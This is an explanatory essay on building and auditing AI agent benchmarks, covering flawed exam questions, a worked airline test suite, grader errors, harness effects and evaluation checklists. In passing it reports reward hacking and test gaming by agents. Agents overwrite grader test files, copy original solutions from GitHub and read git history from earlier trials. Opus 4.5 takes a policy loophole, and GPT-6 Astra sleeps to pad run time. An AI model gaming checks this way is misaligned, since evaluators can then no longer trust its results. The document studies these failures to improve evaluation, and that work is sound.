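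More than 668 questions were usable, because some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues corrected the problem or the answer, models gained roughly 30 to 40 percentage points, and on the full set of text questions most gained 8 to 10. Dividing the second gain by the first suggests that about a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could change a score. However, the repair teams used models' answers as evidence, so some corrections may have moved the official answers towards what models tend to say.

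| Model | Original exam | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |

These early-2026 scores from Zhai and colleagues rose at different rates, but the four models stayed in the same order. The faulty questions therefore distorted claims about how much models know more than they distorted the ranking. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on it and GPT-6.2 Astra came second the following month, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

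A tester who needs hard tasks can avoid some of this trouble by defining difficulty independently of any particular model, for example by how long a task takes a skilled person or how many rules it involves. If the tester uses models to filter tasks, the report should name those models and treat their scores separately.

### Realism, breadth and cost

Patwardhan and colleagues could use open-ended work because they paid experts to grade it. They collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Testing one model therefore took about 2,000 hours of expert time, roughly a working year for one person. Most testers can't afford this for every new model, so they prefer tasks that a program can grade, which tend to be tidier than real work.

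METR accepted this trade-off in its best-known study, which estimated how long a software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about real work. Much of his evidence comes from METR's paper, which lists five differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, so few call for value judgments. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment usually changes only when the model changes it.

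METR also scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model it tested at the time succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. He adds that the engineers METR hired did not know the code they worked on. On problems from METR's own software, its staff were 5 to 18 times as fast as the hired engineers. Employees usually know the code already, so the hired engineers' times may overstate how long a task would take at work.

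METR did not comment on Witkin's article, but it had already answered part of the objection in its paper. It argued that even if its absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that do days or weeks of software work. The arithmetic supports this if the error is the same throughout. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which would delay any given milestone by about 23 months at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months.

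Witkin replies that the error probably varies across tasks. If the time for one-hour tasks is right, but a task labelled ten hours would take a suitable expert only two, then progress from one to the other is one doubling instead of 3.3, and the true trend is much slower. The objection is sound in principle, but his evidence shows only that such an error could exist, not how large it is. A commenter on the article answered that the graph is still useful, and cited a later METR study of other fields as evidence that the trend is not confined to software.

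Witkin and METR agree about realism more than the title of his article suggests, since METR itself published the differences between its tasks and real work. The study is reasonable evidence of fast progress on well-defined software tasks, but much weaker evidence that a model can replace an engineer who has to agree on requirements with colleagues. The low scores on messy tasks also come from models that newer ones have long overtaken, and METR has since built longer tasks.

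AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its index in September, simulates projects lasting several weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of files. It grades the work partly against a list of criteria and partly by comparing submissions with each other. This lets task writers include judgment and presentation while keeping checks that have a definite answer.

On a fixed budget, covering more kinds of work leaves fewer tasks for each. GDPval's gold subset covers 44 occupations with five tasks each, so a single task makes up a fifth of an occupation's score. The subset can support hardly any claim about accountants, though it can support a cautious one about digital work in general. An accounting firm would do better to test models on forty tasks from its own files.

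Task length matters in a similar way. An airline with 200 hours of expert time for writing and solving tasks can have 400 half-hour tasks or 40 five-hour ones. The short tasks give a more precise average, but they don't show whether the agent loses track after several hours. In GDPval's 2025 results, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so a set of short tasks would have overstated their ability. Cost estimates should also allow for a few very long tasks. Half the tasks in GDPval's full set took an expert four hours or less, but the longest took 605 hours. A practical compromise is to have many short tasks and a handful of long ones, with the long ones scored separately from the short ones.

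### Easy tasks and negative cases

If all the tasks in a set are about equally hard, a model slightly below that level fails most of them and a model slightly above it passes most of them. Evaluators can use the set to distinguish these two models, but not to compare two weak models or two strong ones. Including tasks of varied difficulty makes the set useful for a wider range of models and for longer.

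Easy tasks, which testers are often tempted to leave out, can reveal failures in models that solve hard problems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They chose prompts that are easy to explain and solve, and on which a leading model's failure would be surprising. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. A filter like that of Humanity's Last Exam would have removed most of these prompts, because the models usually answer them correctly.

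A set also needs both positive cases, in which the model should do something, and negative cases, in which it shouldn't. Anthropic learned this when it added web search to its Claude app. The team wanted the model to search for the weather, which changes, but not for the founder of Apple, whom the model could name from its training. If every test question had required a search, a model that always searched would have scored 100 percent, and the team might well have trained or prompted the model to do that. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the same model would score 50 percent. The team therefore tested both, and revised the prompts and the evaluation many times to get the balance right.

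Negative cases work best when they closely resemble the positive ones. If every customer entitled to a refund is polite and every customer not entitled to one is rude, an agent can pass by responding to tone. The tester can prevent this by writing pairs of tasks that differ only in the fact that decides the case, such as whether the customer bought insurance.

### A suite of forty tasks

Suppose an airline is deciding whether to let its AI agent handle calls without staff approving each booking. The agent can change bookings and look up current information on the web. The airline has call records and a list of complaints, and it can run about 40 tasks. It divides the tasks into strata, groups that it wants to examine separately, and sets their difficulty by rules that don't depend on any model. An easy task involves one policy rule and one action. A medium task involves two or three rules,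 or a preference that the agent has to weigh, such as when a customer wants a direct flight but would accept one stop. A hard task involves more than three rules, or a customer who gives wrong information or changes their mind halfway through.

| Stratum | Tasks | Easy / medium / hard | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bookings | 8 | 3 / 3 / 2 | Random draw from call records | The most common request |
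| Changes and refunds that the policy allows | 8 | 3 / 3 / 2 | Random draw from call records | Positive cases: the agent should act |
| Changes and refunds that the policy forbids | 8 | 3 / 3 / 2 | Copies of the allowed cases with one fact changed | Negative cases: the agent should refuse |
| Questions that need a web search | 4 | 2 / 1 / 1 | Written by service staff | Catches an agent that relies on old information |
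| Questions that the policy document answers | 4 | 2 / 1 / 1 | Written by service staff | Catches an agent that searches for everything |
| Requests with a necessary detail missing | 4 | 1 / 2 / 1 | Call records, with the detail removed | Real callers are less clear than test writers |
| Past failures | 4 | 0 / 2 / 2 | Complaints | Shows whether known faults have gone |
| **Total** | **40** | **14 / 15 / 11** | | |

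The airline should look at the strata before the total. An agent that fails only four of the eight forbidden-refund tasks scores 36 out of 40, or 90 percent, but it grants half of the refunds it should refuse. With only eight tasks, the true rate could be well above or below one half, but the result justifies writing more tasks of this kind before the agent works alone. A stratum of four tasks can reveal a problem but is too small to measure how common it is.

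The proportions in the suite also differ from those in the airline's calls. If new bookings make up 60 percent of calls, they are underrepresented at 8 tasks out of 40. An agent that passes all 8 bookings and half of the other 32 tasks has a raw score of 24 out of 40, or 60 percent. Weighted by call volume, its score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 percent. The weighted score is a better estimate of how the agent would do on an average day, provided the tasks in each group resemble the calls they represent.

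## Writing, checking and running a task

Eight of the forty tasks in the airline's suite involve a change or refund that the policy forbids. Suppose a member of the test team drafts one in which Tom Reyes, an invented customer without insurance, wants a refund for two $240 tickets to Denver. The policy allows refunds only for insured customers, so the writer programs the grader to pass any trial that leaves the database unchanged. This grader would pass an agent that never replied to Tom, and it could fail one that helped him in a way that changed the database.

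An agent task normally has an instruction, a starting environment, a grader and a reference solution. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), all four are present in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. The environment is usually a container, a sealed package of software and files that starts the same way every time. METR advises task writers to get feedback on a written specification, including the scoring rubric, before they build anything, so that they can fix design faults before doing much work.

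### The reference solution

A reference solution is a known piece of work that meets the success criteria. It proves that the task is possible and lets the writer check the grader. To produce one, the writer works through Tom's case and finds that the policy lets uninsured customers exchange a ticket for travel credit, minus a fee. A good agent would offer this, but if Tom accepts, the database changes, so the agent fails. The draft also doesn't say whether Tom would accept credit, so the model that plays him might take it in one trial and hang up in the next.

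Anthropic's test for this kind of ambiguity is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether a trial passed. One service manager might pass an agent that politely refuses the refund and stops there, while another might fail it for not mentioning the credit. Both verdicts are reasonable, so the task needs revising. Anthropic also asks whether the experts could pass the task themselves.

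A grader that accepts the reference solution may still accept everything else. METR's *Quality Assurance* guide therefore recommends that writers submit an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one they have, and confirm that each gets the expected score. For Tom's task, the invalid solution could come from an agent that says nothing. This takes a minute to try and would have exposed the flaw in the draft. The writer should also compare the grader with the instruction line by line. For the manually checked tasks in *TerminalWorld* (2026), another command-line benchmark, four of the researchers ran the reference solutions step by step and made sure that the instructions stated everything the tests required.

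### An independent attempt and pilot trials

Someone other than the writer should then try the task. In METR's procedure, this person knows only the prompt, has reasonable skill in the field, and gets the same software, files and restrictions as the agent. They time themselves and log their progress regularly, such as every half hour. These records show how hard the task is and whether the scoring makes sense. The tester may use AI tools if they record which ones. If a task takes too long to attempt in full, METR accepts a shorter check, in which the tester reads the instructions, explores the environment, describes an approach and estimates how long the task would take.

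Task writers should also ask how an expert would do the job, according to *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, which sets the rules for submitting tests to the UK's AI Security Institute. Experts often have their own tools and shortcuts, and a writer who doesn't know about them may build a task that is harder than the real work.

Suppose an airline employee takes the agent's place. She refuses the refund, gives Tom $400 in credit, and passes. The writer then runs ten pilot trials, and the agent fails them all by giving Tom $440. The policy document reads "a $40 cancellation fee applies", and the employee knew from her training that the fee is per passenger. METR lists this among common task bugs, since people succeed by using information that the agent doesn't have.

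| Part | First draft | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction for the simulated customer | Cancel the Denver flight and get your money back | The same, plus: you have no insurance; if the agent refuses a refund, ask what else is possible and accept travel credit |
| Starting environment | One database for all trials, with today's date | A fresh copy of the database for each trial, always dated ten days before the flight |
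| Policy document | A $40 cancellation fee applies | A $40 cancellation fee applies to each passenger |
| Reference solution | None | Refuse the refund, offer $400 in credit, wait for Tom to agree, cancel both tickets and issue the credit |
| Grader | Pass if the database is unchanged | Pass if Tom's tickets show as cancelled, he has $400 in credit, and nothing else is different |

The airline should also correct the fee in the policy document that its deployed agent uses. If it changes only the test, the agent will pass and real customers will get the wrong credit. The task needs a fixed date because its meaning would otherwise change once the flight had left. After these repairs, the writer has to rerun the reference solution, the silent agent and the pilot trials, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

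Anthropic regards a 0 percent pass rate over many trials, such as 100, as more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent, at least with the best models. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation unless the agent hardly ever succeeds, because even an agent with a 3 percent chance of success on each trial would fail 100 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). But you can't tell from a hundred failures alone whether a task is broken or just too hard. Suppose 5 of a suite's 100 tasks are broken. If a weak agent fails every trial on 80 tasks, including the broken ones, only one in 16 of those tasks is broken. If a strong agent fails every trial on only 7, five of the seven are broken. Anthropic's rule therefore works better as models improve, and less well for tasks that the writer deliberately made too hard for current models.

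Erratic results are also worth investigating, such as METR's example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task. The instruction may have two plausible readings, a tool may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn most of the points. The writer can only notice this by running the task repeatedly. Whole suites need repeated runs too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

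The writer must read transcripts to learn which explanation is right. Anthropic's standard is that failures should seem fair, meaning a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. Black and colleagues require submitters to run the evaluation on a leading model and check the logs for tool failures and similar problems. Submitters must also supply a log in which a model or a person completes at least one task in each category.

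### Faults in published tasks

Experienced evaluators have made similar mistakes. Anthropic reports that several tasks in METR's time-horizon suite asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Models that stopped at the stated score, as Claude did, failed, while models that ignored the target scored better. This fault could change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests assumed a particular file path, so an agent could write a perfect script and still fail. Each fault takes about one line to correct, by changing the first grader to accept the stated score and adding the file path to the second instruction.

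Files left over from earlier trials can raise or lower scores. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history, a record of changes to the code, from previous trials. Leftover files can also fill the disk, making many trials fail for the same reason, one unrelated to the agent's ability. Starting each trial in a clean environment prevents both problems.

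METR's revision of its task suite gives some idea of how common faults are. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of the suite's 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained an error. Almost a third of the tasks therefore needed removal or repair after METR had published results based on them. Scores from the old and new suites are not directly comparable, so METR measured 14 models again.

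### A checklist for agent benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist based on 17 agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. It rests on two conditions. The first, task validity, is that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Shortcuts and impossible tasks violate this condition. The second, outcome validity, is that the check gives a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. The third part of the checklist covers reporting, because designers can't always fully meet both conditions.

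| Part of the checklist | Items | What the designer should ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3 | The prompt states software versions; outside services are available and their usage limits don't interfere; an interruption stops the test |
| Environment | 3 | Nothing remains from earlier tasks; the agent cannot reach the answers; the setup stays the same after release |
| Implementation | 4 | The official answers and the setup are correct; an automatic reference solution works; somebody has investigated odd pilot results |
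| Grading text answers | 7 | Equivalent wordings pass; negations, guesses and lists of every possible answer don't; an AI judge is accurate and hard to manipulate |
| Grading code | 7 | The tests are correct and thorough, cover unusual inputs and all parts of the program, and give the same result each time |
| Grading changes to an environment | 3 | Every successful end state passes; the grader notices unrelated changes; a trivial change cannot pass |
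| Grading multistep reasoning | 3 | The task states the answer format; guessing rarely works; an agent cannot raise a quality score without doing the work |
| Reporting | 13 | The report covers data, code, contamination, the ability to be measured, known flaws and their effects, uncertainty and baselines |

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. In τ-bench, 38 percent of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, like Tom's refund, and an agent passed them by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38 percent, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, which tests paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the grader's test files and score 100 percent without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which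 tests writing fast code for graphics chips, varied the numbers it fed to a program but not their arrangement, and overstated how often the programs were correct by 31 percentage points.

Faults also made agents look worse. OSWorld, which tests how well agents use ordinary computer software, relied on live websites. Changes to these sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Black and colleagues recommend replacing such websites with static copies.

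The audit doesn't show that published scores were wrong by these amounts. For example, it shows that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer by cheating, but not that any tested agent did. The counts of seven also depend on how the researchers classify a fault, though a designer has to repair it either way. They use τ-bench's silent agent to illustrate a failure of task validity, but the results page of the UIUC Kang Lab, where some of them work, gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and 50 out of 100 for outcome validity.

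Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One attack sends a database the command SLEEP and measures the delay. The grader checked only for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by including the command anywhere in its query, even if the database never executed it. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points. In another attack, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently in pilot runs that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that the agents could contact the server themselves.

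Other designers have since adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to its own benchmark, in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results, and names the lack of a human baseline as the main remaining gap.

### The harness and the budget

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42 to 95 percent in December 2025 without any change to the model. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce certain results. The benchmark's makers describe the rise in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The model scored 42 percent with CORE-Agent, the harness they had built and used for all models to compare them on equal terms. Running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, raised the score by 36 points to 78 percent. The makers then corrected the grades on eight tasks and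 removed a ninth, which added the other 17 points.

The makers had sensibly run each task three times by hand and used the variation between runs to decide how far an answer could differ from theirs. This caused some of the grading errors, because where the runs gave identical results, graders rejected even correctly rounded answers. In one task the reference answer was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation, and the task they removed needed a dataset that was no longer online. These problems were hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20 percent, because most failures were genuine. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, noticed several of the faults and told the makers, who then checked Opus 4.5's answers on the affected tasks by hand. A fair comparison with older models would require the same check of their answers.

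The harness had a different effect on other models. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51 percent with CORE-Agent, which was the highest score any model had reached with that harness and almost 10 points better than its own score with Claude Code. It was 9 points ahead of Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent and about 36 points behind with Claude Code. The makers don't know why. Newer models may be better adapted to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back a stronger model.

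*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired four harnesses with four models and ran each pair four times on the same tasks, with the same tool permissions and budgets. The study used six benchmarks but left one model out of two of them because it couldn't process images. It ran 52,168 trials, including those for some additional systems and stress tests. The scores below are average percentages on 45 programming problems from SWE-bench.

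| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

MiniMax's model leads DeepSeek's by 30 points with OpenCode, but an evaluator who used only Codex CLI would conclude that DeepSeek's is better. OpenCode did best overall, but on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with a lot of material to keep track of, MiniMax's model scored 21 percent with OpenCode and 87 percent with Codex CLI.

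Zhang and colleagues also separated unsolved tasks from runs that broke down. They call a run a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves something the grader can use, whether or not the answer is right. A run can end cleanly with a wrong answer, or crash after doing work that earns credit. Their combined measure counts only the credit from valid completions:

J = (1/n) Σ UᵢSᵢ,

where n is the number of trials, Sᵢ is the score of trial i between 0 and 1, and Uᵢ is 1 for a valid completion and 0 otherwise. On the SWE-bench problems, MiniMax's model scored slightly higher with DeepAgents than with Codex CLI. By the combined measure, DeepAgents falls from 31.1 to 25.6 percent, while Codex CLI stays at 30.6 and moves ahead.

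Whether a run breaks or finishes cleanly but fails the task doesn't reliably show whether the harness or the model is at fault. On ClawMark, a test of office work that extends over several days, Kimi K2.7 completed every run validly with Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. With OpenCode, it completed 88 percent of runs validly and scored 70. The model could evidently do much of the work, so its clean failures with Codex CLI don't show a lack of ability. In some runs, the model planned an action but never issued it. This happened in 40.5 percent of attempts with Pi CLI and 6.75 percent with Codex CLI, but these runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness, so they explain little of the gap. The distinction between crashes and clean failures mainly helps an evaluator decide whether to look first at time limits and tool formats, as after a crash, or at the transcript,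 as after a clean failure.

Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were 6 percentage points higher with the most computing resources than with the least. The gap between top models is often smaller than that. METR's list of infrastructure bugs includes wrong token or time limits, and queues that keep an agent waiting for the model so long that the service it was using times out. Technical problems can also reduce the number of tasks in a test. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that passes 70 percent of 477 problems would score between 67 and 71 percent on all 500.

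A change of software doesn't always matter this much. When METR moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework, it compared models under the old and new systems. On the original tasks, two of five models did significantly better under the old system. On the revised tasks, however, the three models compared had nearly the same time horizons under both (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for example). Evaluators should still report the harness and limits they used, because readers can't tell from a score alone whether a different setup would have changed it.

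### Which failures to repair

An evaluator who wants to measure a model's full ability has to decide which failures to fix. METR's elicitation guidelines divide failures into three groups. Spurious failures, such as the harness cutting off part of the instructions or the model refusing on ethical grounds, have an easy fix that works for almost any task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have a fix that helps with some tasks and hurts with others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

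METR advises evaluators to improve the prompts, tools and training on a separate set of practice tasks before the real test. During the real test, they should repair every spurious failure, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They should leave real failures alone. They may repair tradeoffs during the test, or work on them beforehand and count any that remain as failures. METR describes this advice as reasoned guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

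The advice suits rule-out evaluations, since an attacker who controls a model may be able to remove its refusals with a little extra training. But if the airline's agent refuses to discuss Tom's booking, Tom doesn't get his credit, so the airline should count the refusal as a failure even if a better prompt would prevent it later.

Evaluators also need evidence from the transcript before they rerun a failed trial. An agent that passes each trial with probability one half would score 75 percent instead of 50 if the evaluator reran every failure once and kept the better result.

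## Defining success and grading the work

The grader for Tom's task checks that he gets $400 in credit and that nothing else in the database changes, so it would pass an agent that lectured Tom about reading the conditions before he buys. If the airline objects to such lectures, it needs a success criterion (a stated condition for counting a trial as successful) that covers the conversation, and a grader that can read the transcript.

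### From an aim to a criterion

"Handle upset customers well" is too vague to grade. An airline can make it checkable by listing what a bad call would contain that a good one wouldn't. The agent might refund the wrong amount, skip the identity check, invent a rule or keep the customer talking for half an hour. The airline can then write each failure as a statement to check against the database or the transcript.

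Anthropic combines several checks to grade a task in which an agent handles a frustrated customer's refund. At the end, the database must show the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. The agent must have verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns of conversation. A language model then judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answers on the policy it had looked up.

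The empathy condition is still vague, since judges would disagree about whether "I'm sorry to hear that" meets it. The airline could replace it with "the agent refers to the problem the customer described and doesn't ask for information it already has". This covers less than empathy does, but two people are more likely to agree on whether an agent has met it. The ten-turn limit is easy to check, but it fails an agent that needs eleven turns to solve a complicated problem. The airline should try each criterion on a few calls that managers have already judged, and look closely at those where the result differs from the manager's judgment.

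The airline also has to combine the graders' results. Anthropic describes three options: every grader must pass the trial, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or some mixture of the two. A mixture suits the refund task. Tone can earn points, but the identity check should be compulsory because politeness doesn't make up for refunding the wrong person.

### What each kind of grader can see

| Grader | What it can check | What it tends to miss | Cost |
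|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Whether a number, name or choice matches the reference | Correct answers in another form; how the model got there | Almost nothing per trial |
| Software tests | How a program behaves on the inputs tried | Other inputs; whether people can read and maintain the code | Cheap to run, but good tests take skilled work |
| Check of the final state | What changed in a database, file or application | The conversation, and anything that left no trace | Cheap to run once the environment exists |
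| Rubric | Many separate qualities of open-ended work | Whatever its writer didn't think of | Expert time to write it, then a person or model to apply it |
| AI judge | Meaning, tone and reasoning in free text | Mistakes that it would make itself | Moderate per trial, plus expert labels to calibrate it |
| Expert comparison | Overall quality, including things nobody listed | Whether the better of two products is good enough | The highest: more than an hour per comparison in GDPval |

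Most serious evaluations combine several of these methods. For a research report, Anthropic suggests checking for an exact match where a question has one right answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. Other checks cover whether the sources support each claim, whether the report includes the facts that any good answer must contain, and whether the sources are authoritative rather than just the first ones the agent found. Experts may still disagree about whether the report is comprehensive.

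A tester can usually start with the cheapest grader that can detect what matters, then add another to check anything the first one misses, such as whether a user agreed to a booking.

### A loophole in the airline's policy

A criterion can also conflict with the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a τ²-bench task that the model failed by finding a loophole. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on these tickets, and the benchmark expects the agent to refuse. But the policy also lets all passengers, even those in basic economy, change cabin if they keep the same flights. Opus 4.5 worked out that it could first upgrade the customer out of basic economy and then change the flights. This would cost the customer more but get him the dates he needed.

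The model followed the wording of the policy but probably defeated its purpose. According to its system card (the developer's report on its testing), quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model also found a second loophole by treating cancellation and rebooking as something other than a modification. The behaviour disappeared after Anthropic stated explicitly that the policy was meant to prevent every path to a modification.

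That follow-up was more informative than the failing grade, which could have meant either that the agent ignores rules or that it follows them literally and this one was never written down. To test whether an agent obeys the written policy, an evaluator should accept every final state the policy permits, including the upgrade. To test whether it can refuse an insistent customer, the evaluator should close the loophole and keep refusal as the criterion. A task can also test whether an agent recognises the purpose behind a rule, if it includes some evidence of that purpose.

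The airline must also decide whose success to measure. The customer was better off, while the airline sold an upgrade but lost a restriction that may be the reason its basic tickets are cheap. Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and acknowledges that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking, in which a model games a rule or objective in an unintended way. Anthropic has an interest in describing its own model favorably, though the policy's wording supports its description here.

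### When the route matters

A grader can judge a run by its result alone if every permitted way of reaching that result is acceptable and any harm would show in it. Neither condition holds when the instruction is about the work itself. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents had to work on a task for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra ended 63 percent of its runs within 5 percent of the requested time, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. But in 14 of 158 Astra runs whose transcripts could be classified, the agent explicitly went to sleep after it appeared to finish, and a grader that checked only the elapsed time would have given those runs full marks.

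How an agent reaches a result also matters when it can get the right result without the ability the task is meant to measure. In a METR study of programming tasks from public projects, some agents found the original developer's solution on GitHub. Their code could pass every test, so METR had to read what the agents had done to find these runs and exclude them.

A grader that prescribes every step can reject good work. One of Anthropic's sample graders, for a security fix, requires the agent to read files in a certain folder, use the file-editing tool and run the tests. An agent that made the same repair from the command line could fail. Process criteria are less likely to reject good work when they state a condition, such as "the customer agreed before the agent charged the card", and let the agent decide how to meet it.

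### Errors in both directions

A grader errs when it accepts a wrong solution or rejects a right one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark reuses tests that the original developers wrote to check their own fix for each problem. Those developers had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix that somebody else might submit.

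Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests. First, a program traced which lines of code the official fix affects, and GPT-5 wrote tests for the lines that no test had exercised. Then GPT-5 wrote faulty versions of the official fix that still passed the tests, and wrote new tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 solutions from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

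One problem concerned how Django, a toolkit for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the official fix converts it first, but 25 of the agents' solutions don't. All 25 passed the original test, which used only a text password, and failed a new one that used other kinds of value. An engineer might call this a bug, or an unusual input that the request never mentioned. In a sample of 100 rejected solutions, the researchers attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handle the main case but not an edge case.

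On 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests wrongly required details specific to the official fix, and the researchers corrected those tests by hand. Even without those 53 problems, the new tests reject 1,683 solutions, or 15.2 percent of the original 11,041, so the finding that many passes were undeserved doesn't depend on the corrections. The original tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI pointed out in July 2026, because their writers wanted to validate one specific change, and a different change may solve the problem just as well.

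Benchmarks can also wrongly score attempts as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts scored as failures on five benchmarks, in which agents used websites, office systems or desktop software. Two AI judges reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the AI judges disagreed. The failing verdict was wrong in 23 cases, or 15.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0). The agent had succeeded in 16 of these, and the task was broken in the other seven.

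The errors depended on the type of grader. WebArena, which grades partly by comparing text, rejected acceptable answers in five of 23 failures. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts. OSWorld, which checks the final state of a computer, missed valid alternative solutions in eight of 57 failures. It also included a task that required the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery data. Five of AssistantBench's 23 failures came from dead search engines and from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block programs. WorkArena, which checks specific records in an office system, had no detected errors among 24 failures, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 10 percent.

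Neither study shows which kind of error is more common, because one examined only passes and the other only failures. Two audits that looked for both kinds got opposite results. *Veritas* (2026) tested official graders, partly by feeding them deliberately flawed work, and found that most defects made them too lenient. In τ²-bench, 57 of 146 tasks had a weak grader. In 24 of these, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison, and in the other 33 that agent failed but a near miss passed. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the official solution even with one block of its changes removed. By contrast, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects found while building a suite of programming tasks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers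 had first blamed the model.

A likely reason for the difference is that people investigate a surprising failure, while an undeserved pass looks like success. METR recommends submitting partly correct solutions, which can expose undeserved passes. Testers also need to submit correct solutions that differ from the reference. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives the example of a tolerance that turns out to be too strict only when somebody submits a correct output in a different order. *Dead Code* also reports passing thresholds that nobody could reach. Its team began solving each case by following the agent's instructions exactly, and recorded how accurate the result was.

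Once testers have checked samples of passes and failures, they can estimate the true success rate:

p = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a,

where s is the reported pass rate, b the share of passes that are undeserved and a the share of failures that should have passed. Suppose b is 20 percent and a is 10 percent. A reported 70 percent then becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59 percent, while a reported 20 percent becomes 24 percent. The correction lowers a high score because there are many passes to get wrong, and raises a low one because there are many failures. Both shares can differ between agents, so testers shouldn't estimate them on one agent and apply them to another.

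### A rubric in which one failure is enough

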